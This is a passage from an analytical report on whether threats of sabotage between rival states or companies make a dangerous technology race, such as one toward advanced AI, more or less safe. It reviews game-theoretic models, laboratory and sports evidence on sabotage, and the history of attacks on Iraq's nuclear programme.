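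The calculation also assumes that North's technology is harmless until North launches it. In Gan's models, a powerful AI system is dangerous every month that a company uses it, and a slower schedule adds more of those months. Delay, including time spent hiding from an attacker or digging a bunker, then makes a catastrophe less likely only if safety research advances fast enough to outweigh the extra exposure.

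### What the attacker can see and what it fears

So far, South has always known how dangerous North's technology is. Suppose instead that it learns the true launch risk only half the time. Otherwise it relies on an estimate that is right on average but that North cannot improve through extra work. North's launch risk is then 0.15, compared with 0.12 if South always knows. If South never learns the truth, extra care gives North no protection, and the launch risk goes back to 0.20. South also attacks more often, 16 percent of the time instead of 10.

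North's payoff is higher if South always knows the launch risk (0.468) than if it never does (0.449), so North has a reason to invite inspectors, provided they don't also help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because this kind of openness can threaten a country's security.

South's motive also matters. Suppose South attacks because it fears defeat rather than disaster, and the probability that it attacks is 0.8 times the chance that North's launch will go well. Every improvement in safety then makes an attack more likely. North launches after about nine months with a risk of 0.48, far higher than the 0.20 it would choose if nobody threatened it. South attacks 42 percent of the time. In this case, better inspection would make North less careful, because South would use what it learned to attack the safer launches.

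## Models of states that disrupt a rising rival

The calculations so far assumed that South follows a fixed rule for attacking, such as a constant yearly rate. In political scientists' models of rising powers, South decides whether to attack after seeing or guessing how much North is growing. Many of these models include only two choices, peace and war. Kenkel and Schram (2023) point out that real states have many options in between, including sanctions, cyberattacks, drone strikes and support for a rival's enemies.

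In *Hassling*, the political scientist Peter Schram (2021) defines hassling as low-level conflict that weakens a rising state, such as sabotaging its weapons programme or arming rebels against its troops. In his models, the rising state grows in military power. The models don't include a disaster that would harm both states or a choice about safety. A threat that slowed a rival's growth would make a dangerous technology safer only if the rival used the extra time for safety work.

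### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Schram argues that low-level attacks on a rising rival can prevent a war, because they can limit the rival's future strength when the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Academics and policymakers have often seen such attacks as a step towards war.

Suppose, for example, that North and South share something worth 1 a year, such as an oilfield, for two years. Each year North offers South a share, and South either accepts it or starts a war. A war costs each side 0.1 and gives the winner everything from then on. South has a 0.8 chance of winning a war this year, but North is growing, so South's chance will fall to 0.2 by next year.

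A war now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to South. A war next year would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so North will offer South only 0.1 next year. Even if North hands over everything this year, peace is worth only 1.1 to South, so South attacks now.

Both would do better if North gave South everything this year and 0.6 next year. South would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and North would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But South knows that by next year North will be strong enough to break its promise.

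Suppose South can spend 0.1 this year on hassling that stops North's growth. South's chance of winning a war next year stays at 0.8, so North will have to offer it 0.7. If North also gives South 0.95 this year, South gets 0.95 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.55 and North gets 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35. Both do better than in a war, and neither has to trust the other.

Schram applies the argument to Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Full-scale war followed in Iraq in 2003 and in Ukraine in 2022, so if hassling prevented war there, it did so only temporarily.

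In the example above, North doesn't choose how fast to grow, so the attack slows it only by doing damage, and the threat of attack doesn't change its behavior. But a rising state can sometimes restrain itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often create demilitarised zones or abandon armament programmes to avoid preventive wars. If North could stop its own growth in a way South could verify, South wouldn't need to spend 0.1 on hassling, and the two would have more to share.

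Hassling might also prevent war without slowing the rising state. Liu (2021), in *Hassling as Money Burning*, argues that some low-level conflicts would continue even after a major war, so they make victory less valuable. The declining state then has less reason to start the war.

### How far a state dares to grow

In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram (2020) models a rising state, North, that chooses how much to grow. South sees this choice and can then start a war before the growth takes effect, hassle North to undo some of the growth, or accept it. If South does not start a war, it offers North a share of something worth 1, and North either accepts the offer or goes to war.

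In Schram's numerical examples, North starts with a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and a war lowers North's payoff by 0.4 and South's by 0.1. Growth of 0.1 adds 0.1 to North's chance of winning a later war, and hassling of 0.1 by South subtracts 0.1. Hassling by an amount *h* lowers South's own payoff by *h*² / *F*, where *F* measures South's ability to hassle.

One more unit of hassling saves South one unit in the later bargain and costs it about 2*h* / *F*, so South does best to choose *h* = *F* / 2. If South's payoff from hassling this much is at least as high as its payoff from war, North can grow without provoking a war. The most that North can grow is therefore

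limit = combined cost of war + *F* / 4.

If *F* is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Suppose North grows by that much. South hassles by 0.25, so North's chance of winning a later war is 0.5 + 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.875. Such a war would be worth 0.875 − 0.4 = 0.475 to North, so South offers North that much and keeps 0.525. Hassling lowers South's payoff by 0.125, leaving it with 0.40, the same as it would expect from a war at the start.

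The limit rises when South is better at hassling, because South tolerates more growth if it can deal with it at little loss to itself. If South couldn't hassle at all, under the formula North could grow by 0.5 and keep all of it. With an *F* of 0.5, the threat of hassling leads North to attempt 0.625, but the hassling itself leaves it with only 0.375.

If the growth came from a dangerous technology, both numbers could affect safety. North might move testers into development to reach 0.625, and South's attacks might then destroy some of North's computers. The technology would arrive later than planned and with less testing. The delay would make up for the lost testing only if enough testers kept working during it.

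### When better hassling backfires

North usually doesn't know exactly how good South is at hassling. Syria, for instance, knew that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Schram thinks Syria probably didn't know in 2007 that Israel could disable its air defences with a cyberattack. In his model, South's hassling ability depends partly on what everyone can see and partly on a factor only South knows, which makes it either weak or strong.

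North can stay within the limit for a weak South, which never leads to war. Or it can go up to the higher limit for a strong South, which leads to war if South turns out to be weak. Schram gives two examples in which South visibly improves:

- In the first, *F* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for a weak South and from 1 to 1.1 for a strong one. Each type is equally likely.
- In the second, *F* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for a weak South and from 0.7 to 1.3 for a strong one. South is weak with a probability of 0.2.

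His formulas give these results:

| | First example, before | First example, after | Second example, before | Second example, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that North attempts | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Growth left if South is weak | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.375 | None (war) |
| Growth left if South is strong | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Payoff of a weak South | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
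| Payoff of a strong South | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| North's expected payoff | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.24 |

In the first example, North holds back because it fears that South is weak, which benefits a strong South. The improvement makes the two types of South more alike, so North holds back less and a strong South loses some of this benefit. Schram says that South has become more predictable, and he sees a similar pattern in the Cold War, when the superpowers got better at covert operations. The Soviet Union could then expect that if it invaded Afghanistan, the United States would arm rebels rather than go to war.

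In the second example, the improvement lets a strong South tolerate so much more growth that North accepts a 20 percent chance of war. Before the improvement, North would have taken this gamble only if South's chance of being weak was below about 12 percent. Afterwards, it takes the gamble whenever that chance is below 33 percent.

Schram proves that in this model a visible improvement leaves South worse off only if it makes South more predictable or emboldens North. He counts South as worse off only if neither type of South gains and at least one type loses.

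North also does worse in both examples, with its average remaining growth falling from 0.25 to 0.225 in the first and from 0.295 to 0.14 in the second. But with other numbers, better hassling can leave the target with more growth. If South were strong with probability 0.7 in the first example, and a strong South's *F* rose only to 1.05, North's average remaining growth would rise slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21.

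North's uncertainty about South's ability can slow North down or lead to war. Before the improvement in the first example, North would attempt 0.75 if it knew that South was strong. Because it isn't sure, it attempts only 0.625. After the improvement in the second example, North would attempt 0.65 if it knew that South was weak, but it attempts 0.825, which leads to war. Secrecy about an attacker's ability therefore restrains a target only if the target is unwilling to risk war.

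In the model, an improvement never makes South worse off if South keeps it secret or if it also makes South better at fighting a war. The second is true because a weak South's payoff equals what it would get from war, and the improvement raises that payoff.

Hassling can also deter growth altogether if it is effective enough. In the formula, once *F* reaches 2, South undoes all the growth that it tolerates, so North wouldn't attempt growth that cost it anything. MAIM supposes that the threat of hassling alone can stop a project, but this would require South to undo so much of the growth that the rest wasn't worth the cost to North. Schram doubts that many states could do this, because a determined rival may accept enormous losses or find ways to protect its programme.

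### Iraq and the expectation of a limited attack

Schram uses his model to explain why Saddam Hussein kept United Nations weapons inspectors out of Iraq before the American invasion of 2003, even though Iraq was not building the weapons they were looking for. The United States had responded to similar behavior in 1998 with four days of bombing, and in recorded discussions one of Saddam's advisers predicted more air strikes rather than an invasion. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI agent that he had been more worried about revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran, and that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike. Schram argues that if the United States had been worse at limited strikes, war would have seemed more likely and Saddam might have been more open.

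Saddam's fear of Iran could explain much of this without the model, and nobody can know what he would have done if the United States had been worse at air strikes. The case is also about secrecy rather than building faster. Schram counts keeping the inspectors out as a form of growth because it protected Iraq's military secrets. If his reading is right, the expectation of a limited attack made Iraq more secretive.

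### When the attacker cannot see the programme

Schram's model assumes that South sees North's growth perfectly, an assumption that fits an invasion better than a secret laboratory. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a target whose progress is uncertain. As Schram describes their model, South receives only an imperfect signal of North's investment, and North doesn't know in advance what the signal will show. Bas and Coe find that a state can become more likely to carry out preventive attacks as it gets better at them.

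In an invented example, South thinks there is a 30 percent chance that North has an advanced weapons programme. If there is one and South leaves it alone, South would lose 10. South's spies report an advanced programme 80 percent of the time if there is one, and 20 percent of the time if there isn't. After such a report, South puts the probability at 63 percent, so its expected loss from doing nothing is 6.3.

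If the only way to stop the programme is a war that reduces South's payoff by 7, South never attacks. If South can stop it with a precise strike that reduces its payoff by 4, it attacks after every alarming report. South then attacks 38 percent of the time, and in more than a third of those cases North has no advanced programme.

North can cut its chance of suffering a strike from 80 to 20 percent by keeping its programme slow, so the threat of a strike slows the programme if North can't hide its speed. If North can make a fast programme look slow, the threat gives it a reason to do that instead, because it gets the same protection without slowing down.

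Hiding stops working if South expects it, because South will then ignore reassuring reports. If South thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an advanced programme, its expected loss is 3, and it still doesn't strike. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, its expected loss is 5, and it strikes whatever its spies report, even if North has no programme.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a 2014 model by Debs and Monteiro with a similar result. Uncertainty can lead to preventive war whether or not the rising state is trying to shift the balance of power. Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American government wrongly believed that Saddam had a weapons programme. Schram uses the same war to support a different argument, in which Saddam thought that a limited strike was the most likely response.

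### Growing slowly to show good intentions

South may also be unsure how hostile North is. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, study a rising state that knows its own aims and chooses how much to grow. Its rival can then do nothing, hassle it or go to war. In their model, the limited option of hassling prevents war and lets the rising state show its aims by holding back.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that growth is worth 5 to a hostile North and 2 to a friendly one. If South hassles North for growing, and North loses 3 as a result, a hostile North still grows but a friendly one doesn't, so South can tell which it faces. If South could respond only with a war in which North would lose 10, neither type would grow and South would learn nothing. Hassling doesn't stop the hostile type in this example, and that type may be the most willing to take risks with a dangerous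 technology.

A state might also respond to disruption by going to war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a powerful state may hold back a weaker state's economic growth because it fears for its security. If the constraint is severe enough, the weaker state may choose war even though it will probably lose, because victory would let it invest freely. A campaign to slow a project could therefore start the war that hassling is supposed to prevent.

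### Mutual sabotage between the United States and China

In Root's Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, either country can sabotage the other. To illustrate with payoffs that are not Root's own, suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage gives a country a higher payoff whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0), so both countries choose it.

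Playing the game repeatedly often makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another round, lasting cooperation is worth 30 to each country, while a country that attacks first and then faces sabotage in every later round gets only 13. In Root's model, however, repeated play makes the rivalry worse.

His "wonder weapons", which come from breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence, suggest how the threat of later punishment could fail to deter an attack. Suppose the first attack gives the attacker a 50 percent chance of escaping punishment by reaching the next round with permanent dominance, worth 60. The attack is then worth 4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10) = 35.5, more than the 30 from cooperation.

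The shared risks that Root adds, such as misuse of the technology or the loss of control over it, could reverse the result of the one-round example. Suppose each country that chooses sabotage adds an expected loss of 1.5 for both. A country that sabotages a cooperating rival then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If its rival sabotages, it gets −2 by sabotaging too and −1.5 by cooperating, so both countries cooperate. But if the risk didn't depend on their choices, it would cancel out, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, and both would choose sabotage again.

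In Root's first game, neither country can change how much it tests in response to an attack, so the slower growth under mutual sabotage is not evidence that either country develops the technology more carefully.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* instead models countries that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, until someone builds artificial general intelligence, each country repeatedly chooses whether to hold back, race openly or race in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some secret racing, but a country that cheats to be first will stop only if it expects its rival to catch it.

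The threat of punishment also weakens as the technology gets closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. A threat of sabotage that depends on detection would weaken for the same reason. If South needs six months to find and disrupt a secret project, it can't stop one that will finish in four. RAND recommends developing ways to verify restraint without revealing sensitive information. These might also let a project prove that it is going slowly without showing an attacker where to strike.

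## Laboratory experiments and data from sport

In the models so far, rivals work out their best responses and carry them out. Experiments and sports records show whether real people do this. They bear on two links between sabotage and safety: whether competitors take more risks after falling behind, and whether people who expect sabotage work less carefully.

### Risk taking by players who are behind

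Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the first link in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The participants raced in pairs. As in the race that *Humans Are More Diverse* gives to AI language models, a Safe step added 1 to a company's progress and an Unsafe step added 1.5. An Unsafe step also earned the player more in that round. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

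The winner's chance of losing everything was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The paper calls this loss a "setback", but it came from the winner's own bad luck, not from an attack. It happened after the last round, so no player had to decide how to continue after a setback. A player could fall behind only by taking fewer Unsafe steps than its rival.

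This table shows how often players chose Unsafe after the first round, and what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected payoff, both always Safe | Expected payoff, both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would have earned almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe. But a player who expected a rival to always choose Unsafe still had a reason to do the same, because always choosing Safe against that rival would have earned only 5.4, compared with 6.8 for always choosing Unsafe.

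Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Each participant had first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, and this choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race. Players did choose Unsafe more often in a 10 percent version, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

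The rival's last move was a much better predictor of what a player would do. If a player had just chosen Safe and the two companies were level, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would turn a 50 percent chance into 65 percent.

Position in the race mattered less. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. To fall one step behind, a player had to choose Safe in two rounds while its rival chose Unsafe. This effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice in the race (*p* = 0.11). It also came from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

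This finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the paper's combined estimates give the opposite result, with the player who was ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that ignores how the effect varied with the previous round's choices, being behind had no clear effect. One reason may be that players fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their rivals. They were probably more cautious people, and their caution would hide some of the effect of being behind. Sabotage, by contrast, would set back bold players as well as cautious ones.

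The experiment suggests that a project set back by sabotage would become modestly less careful, provided both rivals were being careful before the attack. If the association is causal, a setback of one step would raise the victim's chance of cutting corners by about 7 percentage points. Its rival might then follow, but on these estimates the rival's chance would rise by only about 1 point in the next round. A real victim might react more strongly because it would know the setback was deliberate. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

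### Working under the threat of sabotage

In the contest models, the prospect of sabotage usually makes players work less. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested this with 160 students, who worked in groups of eight for half an hour, preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Afterwards, each student counted the other seven students' envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same, as did a postal worker who had no stake in the result.

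Students in some groups earned a dollar for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In other groups, they could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output. In some of these bonus groups, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the rest, the students' assessments of each other counted too, so a student could improve their chance of the bonus by undercounting or underrating a rival's work.

| | No bonus | Bonus, no sabotage | Bonus, sabotage possible |
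|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per student | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality, rated by the postal worker | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Output adjusted for quality | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| The same output, as other students assessed it | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus made students work harder only when sabotage was impossible. When sabotage was possible, they produced 17 percent fewer envelopes and 22 percent less output after adjusting for quality. The published version of the paper (2010) also concludes that tournaments raised effort only when there were no office politics.

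The students finished their envelopes before anyone could sabotage their work, so the threat of sabotage must have caused the drop in output. Assessment by other students was not enough to cause it, since output without a bonus was much the same whether or not those assessments affected pay.

The fall in quality is the result in this section that comes closest to evidence about safety. Under threat, the students made fewer envelopes and took less care over each one, rather than trading quantity for quality. This resembles a project that cuts both development and testing. The resemblance is limited, because a badly addressed envelope harms nobody else, and because sabotage directly reduced the reward for quality by letting rivals refuse credit for good work. Everyone also worked for the same half hour, so no student could escape the threat by finishing early.

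Expectations seem to explain the effect. Only about 60 percent of the students who faced possible sabotage expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with almost 90 percent of all students in the experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the threat of sabotage no longer had a measurable effect on output. But they asked about expectations at the end of the session, when some students who had done poor work may already have decided that the others would be unfair to them.

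The students were right to expect sabotage. When sabotage could win them the bonus, fewer than half of their counts of each other's envelopes were correct, compared with almost 80 percent when there was no bonus. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Students mostly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had, and on average they reported a lead of four envelopes as a lead of three, so a student who expected this had less reason to get ahead.

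Amegashie's *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* reports that in another experiment, a contest for status by Charness and colleagues (2012), the opportunity for sabotage seriously harmed performance.

### Larger prizes and attacks without gain

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) studied the effect of a larger prize when sabotage is always possible. In the experiment, 336 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each group, one student acted as an employer and chose how much more the winner would earn than the two losers. The other three each chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Each unit of effort raised a player's own output by one, and each unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one. Luck also affected the results.

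In the basic version of the game, the averages were:

| | Equal pay | A prize for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output | 13.6 | 16.0 |

Harbring and Irlenbusch found that effort was about 50% higher with a prize than under equal pay, but sabotage nearly doubled and destroyed most of the extra output. Both effort and sabotage rose as the prize grew, though less steeply than their model predicted. Each extra 100 units of prize added about 11 units of effort and 4 of sabotage, compared with 29 and 8 in the model.

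This doesn't contradict the envelope result, because Carpenter and colleagues kept the prize fixed and varied whether sabotage was possible, while Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the prize. Players can work harder for a larger prize and still work less than they would if sabotage were impossible. A prize as large as dominance over a new technology might therefore produce both hard work and heavy sabotage.

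In both experiments, people also sabotaged rivals when they had nothing to gain. Under equal pay, players still paid for an average of 5.7 units of sabotage. In the envelope experiment, students underrated their rivals by about one envelope even when their assessments did not count. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this may be an emotional response to competition.

Fear of being sabotaged may be another motive for sabotage. Students in the envelope experiment who expected honest reports about their own work undercounted each rival's output by about 0.9 fewer envelopes. They may have been returning the fairness they expected. But honest people may also expect others to be honest, in which case expecting sabotage would not itself lead people to commit it.

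Harbring and Irlenbusch found two ways to reduce sabotage. The basic instructions used neutral terms, asking players to choose "number A" and "number B". When the instructions instead described an employer and employees and called the destructive activity "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When all four players could send each other text messages, it fell to 4.4 and output more than doubled, partly because the employers then tended to offer high, equal wages.

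In the last round, however, the ability to communicate no longer affected effort or sabotage. A similar problem could arise near the end of a technology race, when rivals have little future cooperation left to protect. Amegashie describes another experiment, by Harbring and colleagues (2007), in which players sabotaged each other less when the victim could see who had done it. If governments behave the same way, being able to trace cyberattacks would help prevent them.

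### Fouls and other sabotage in sport

Football leagues used to award two points for a win and one for a draw. They later began awarding three points for a win, which made winning much more valuable than drawing.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2006) used this change in Spain to see how a larger prize affects sabotage. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the study measured productive effort by the number of forwards and shots on goal, and sabotage by the number of defenders and yellow cards. Other things about football might have changed at the same time, so Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared league matches with the same teams' matches in another competition, where the rewards stayed the same. If yellow cards rose more in the league, the new rule probably caused the difference.

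According to Carpenter and colleagues, the larger prize in the league tended to make teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play. The two effects cancelled out, much as in the laboratory, so the number of goals did not change overall.

Yellow cards and the number of defenders are imperfect measures of sabotage. Referees show yellow cards for some offences that do not harm an opponent. Extra defenders are closer to hardening than to sabotage, because they protect a team's own goal. Yellow cards are therefore the better evidence of sabotage.

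*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, examined whether the stronger or weaker side sabotages more, using 765 matches in Germany's top football division from 2005 to 2008. The study used betting odds to measure how unequal the teams were, each team's share of the fouls to measure sabotage, and successful tackles to measure productive effort. Favourites made more successful tackles, while underdogs committed more of the fouls. Matches between unequal teams were also less intense.

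This fits the model by Deutscher and colleagues, in which the laggard sabotages more, and Prinz and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. Possession may be a simpler explanation for some of the difference, since a weaker team usually has the ball less and players commit many of their fouls while trying to win it back.

Results from judo are similar. Amegashie describes a study by Balafoutas and colleagues (2012) of 1,422 fights at world championships, before and after a 2009 rule change that gave fighters less to lose by breaking up an opponent's attack in an unsporting way. Such behavior became much more common. Weaker fighters were more likely to do it, and stronger fighters were more likely to be the victims. The judo data are better evidence than the data on football fouls that competitors sabotage more when they have less to lose by it, because the rule change left the fighters'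 basic task the same.

Attacks also seem to be more common when competitors are closely matched. In some British horse races, called handicaps, the better horses carry extra weight to give the weaker ones a fair chance. Brown and Chowdhury (2012) studied 9,646 races from 2010. They defined sabotage as any interference with another horse or jockey, such as forcing a horse off its line or stealing a jockey's whip. Jockeys in handicap races were substantially more likely to interfere. If technology races work the same way, an attack that lets the laggard catch up could make further attacks more likely.

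Horses might also collide more often in handicaps simply because they run closer together. Amegashie notes that 847 of the 2,564 allegations of interference that year, or about a third, led to a guilty verdict. It was often hard to establish who had done what even with a crowd and officials watching, and it would be much harder between states that hide their attacks.

None of these sports studies measures whether victims became more reckless.

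### Adding a threat of sabotage to a safety race

The race by Fernández Domingos and Han includes a choice about safety but no attacks, and the sabotage experiments include attacks but no danger to both sides. An experiment could combine the two by changing three rules of the race.

First, both players should lose everything if there is an accident. In the original race, only the winner can have an accident, so a player can avoid the danger by losing. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies and show that, at a maximum risk of 90 percent, the best is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy ends up half a step behind and so avoids the risk of an accident.

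Second, the race should end when a player reaches a finish line. In the original, chance decides when the race ends, so a threatened player couldn't protect itself by hurrying. With a finish line at 12 steps, for example, a player needs 12 rounds if it always chooses Safe and 8 if it always chooses Unsafe.

Third, some players should face attacks that each move them back by, say, two steps. A computer should decide at random when these happen, at least in the first experiment. The players could then take part in one of three versions:

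| Version | Chance of attack in each round | At least one attack in 12 Safe rounds | At least one attack in 8 Unsafe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional sabotage | 5% | 46% | 34% |
| Conditional sabotage | 1% after a Safe choice, 5% after an Unsafe one | 11% | 34% |

The launch-date calculation predicts that players will choose Unsafe more often than usual in the unconditional version and less often in the conditional one.

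The researchers should analyze the rounds before and after any attack separately. Choices before an attack would show the effect of the threat. In the unconditional version, the researchers could also compare victims with players who faced the same risk but were not attacked. Who fell behind would depend only on chance, so this comparison would avoid the problem in the original experiment, where cautious players fell behind because of their own choices.

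The experiment would need more players than the original, which had between 97 and 136 per version. In the original, a difference of 8 percentage points in Unsafe choices between two versions was about a third of a standard deviation. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large requires about 135 players per version, and a difference half as large requires about 540. The two players in a pair also influence each other, which raises these numbers further.

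A second experiment could let players decide whether to attack and let them spend a round on protection. Players might attack to win or because they feared being attacked. To separate these motives, an attack should also destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and in some pairs only one player should be able to attack. That player would have no attack to fear, so if players attacked more often in pairs where both could, the extra attacks would probably come from fear.

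## What sabotaged nuclear programmes did next

Governments that tried to build nuclear weapons, including those of Iraq, Iran and Nazi Germany, have lost reactors, scientists and years of work to enemy attacks. These losses are far greater than the £2 prize a player risks in a laboratory race. The histories of these programmes give some evidence of whether a project that has been attacked speeds up, gets more money, hides and fortifies its work, or takes more or less care to prevent accidents.

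A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. Enrichment raises that share, ideally to about 90 percent for a weapon. Modern programmes usually enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges.

### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

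Osirak was a 70-megawatt research reactor that France supplied to Iraq. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, describes two attacks that failed to stop the project. Israel damaged the reactor's core in 1979 while it awaited shipment from a French port, and Iranian jets hit secondary buildings at the site near Baghdad in September 1980. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

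Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said that the strike had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it caused no substantial delay. Part of the disagreement is about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter collected several estimates. The last column below shows how long each rate would take to produce 5 kilograms, which is enough for a bomb of the most sophisticated design:

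| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the strike | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

These figures concern what the reactor could physically produce, but Iraq would also have had to produce the plutonium unnoticed. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, while French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. France, which supplied the fuel, would have been able to see the extra consumption and cut off the supply.

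Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. He thinks losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which brought scientific, engineering and supply problems that it could not overcome. Reiter replies that Iraq had not finished designing a working weapon by 1991 either, so it would have had no bomb whichever material it used. But Kenneth Pollack, a former American official quoted by Reiter, thinks the strike delayed Iraq just long enough for the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end the programme.

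*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to reach a position between these two. The strike pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The CIA had judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the strike was a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-term ambitions.

How much the strike changed Iraq's behavior depends partly on what Iraq was doing before it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist, wrote that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. If he was right, the strike intensified an existing effort. But several people who knew the programme have called Hamza unreliable, and Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the strike as "directionless and disorganized".

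Iraq greatly expanded its programme afterwards. Saddam had kept the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in prison since 1979. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back to the programme, telling him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

The larger figures seem to describe the whole programme as inspectors found it in 1991, so they don't show how quickly staff and spending rose after the strike. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* says that early estimates put the programme's total value at about $5 billion and later ones at double that, and that the inspector David Kay put the number of scientists at about 7,000 in October 1991. Some of the extra money also paid for enrichment, which was the harder route. Iraq had already bought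 a reactor, but it had to develop enrichment technology largely in secret and tried several methods at once.

Iraq's programme remained slow despite having more money. Fields describes fitful progress from 1981 to 1987. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) summarises Braut-Hegghammer's finding that secrecy slowed the work. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994. This fits the estimate in the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

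The clearest case of rushing came nine years after the strike on Osirak. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one or two weapons from highly enriched uranium that it already had under international safeguards. The Washington Institute says this could not have succeeded before 1991. Iraq was hurrying because it faced a military coalition and an approaching war, not because of the strike.

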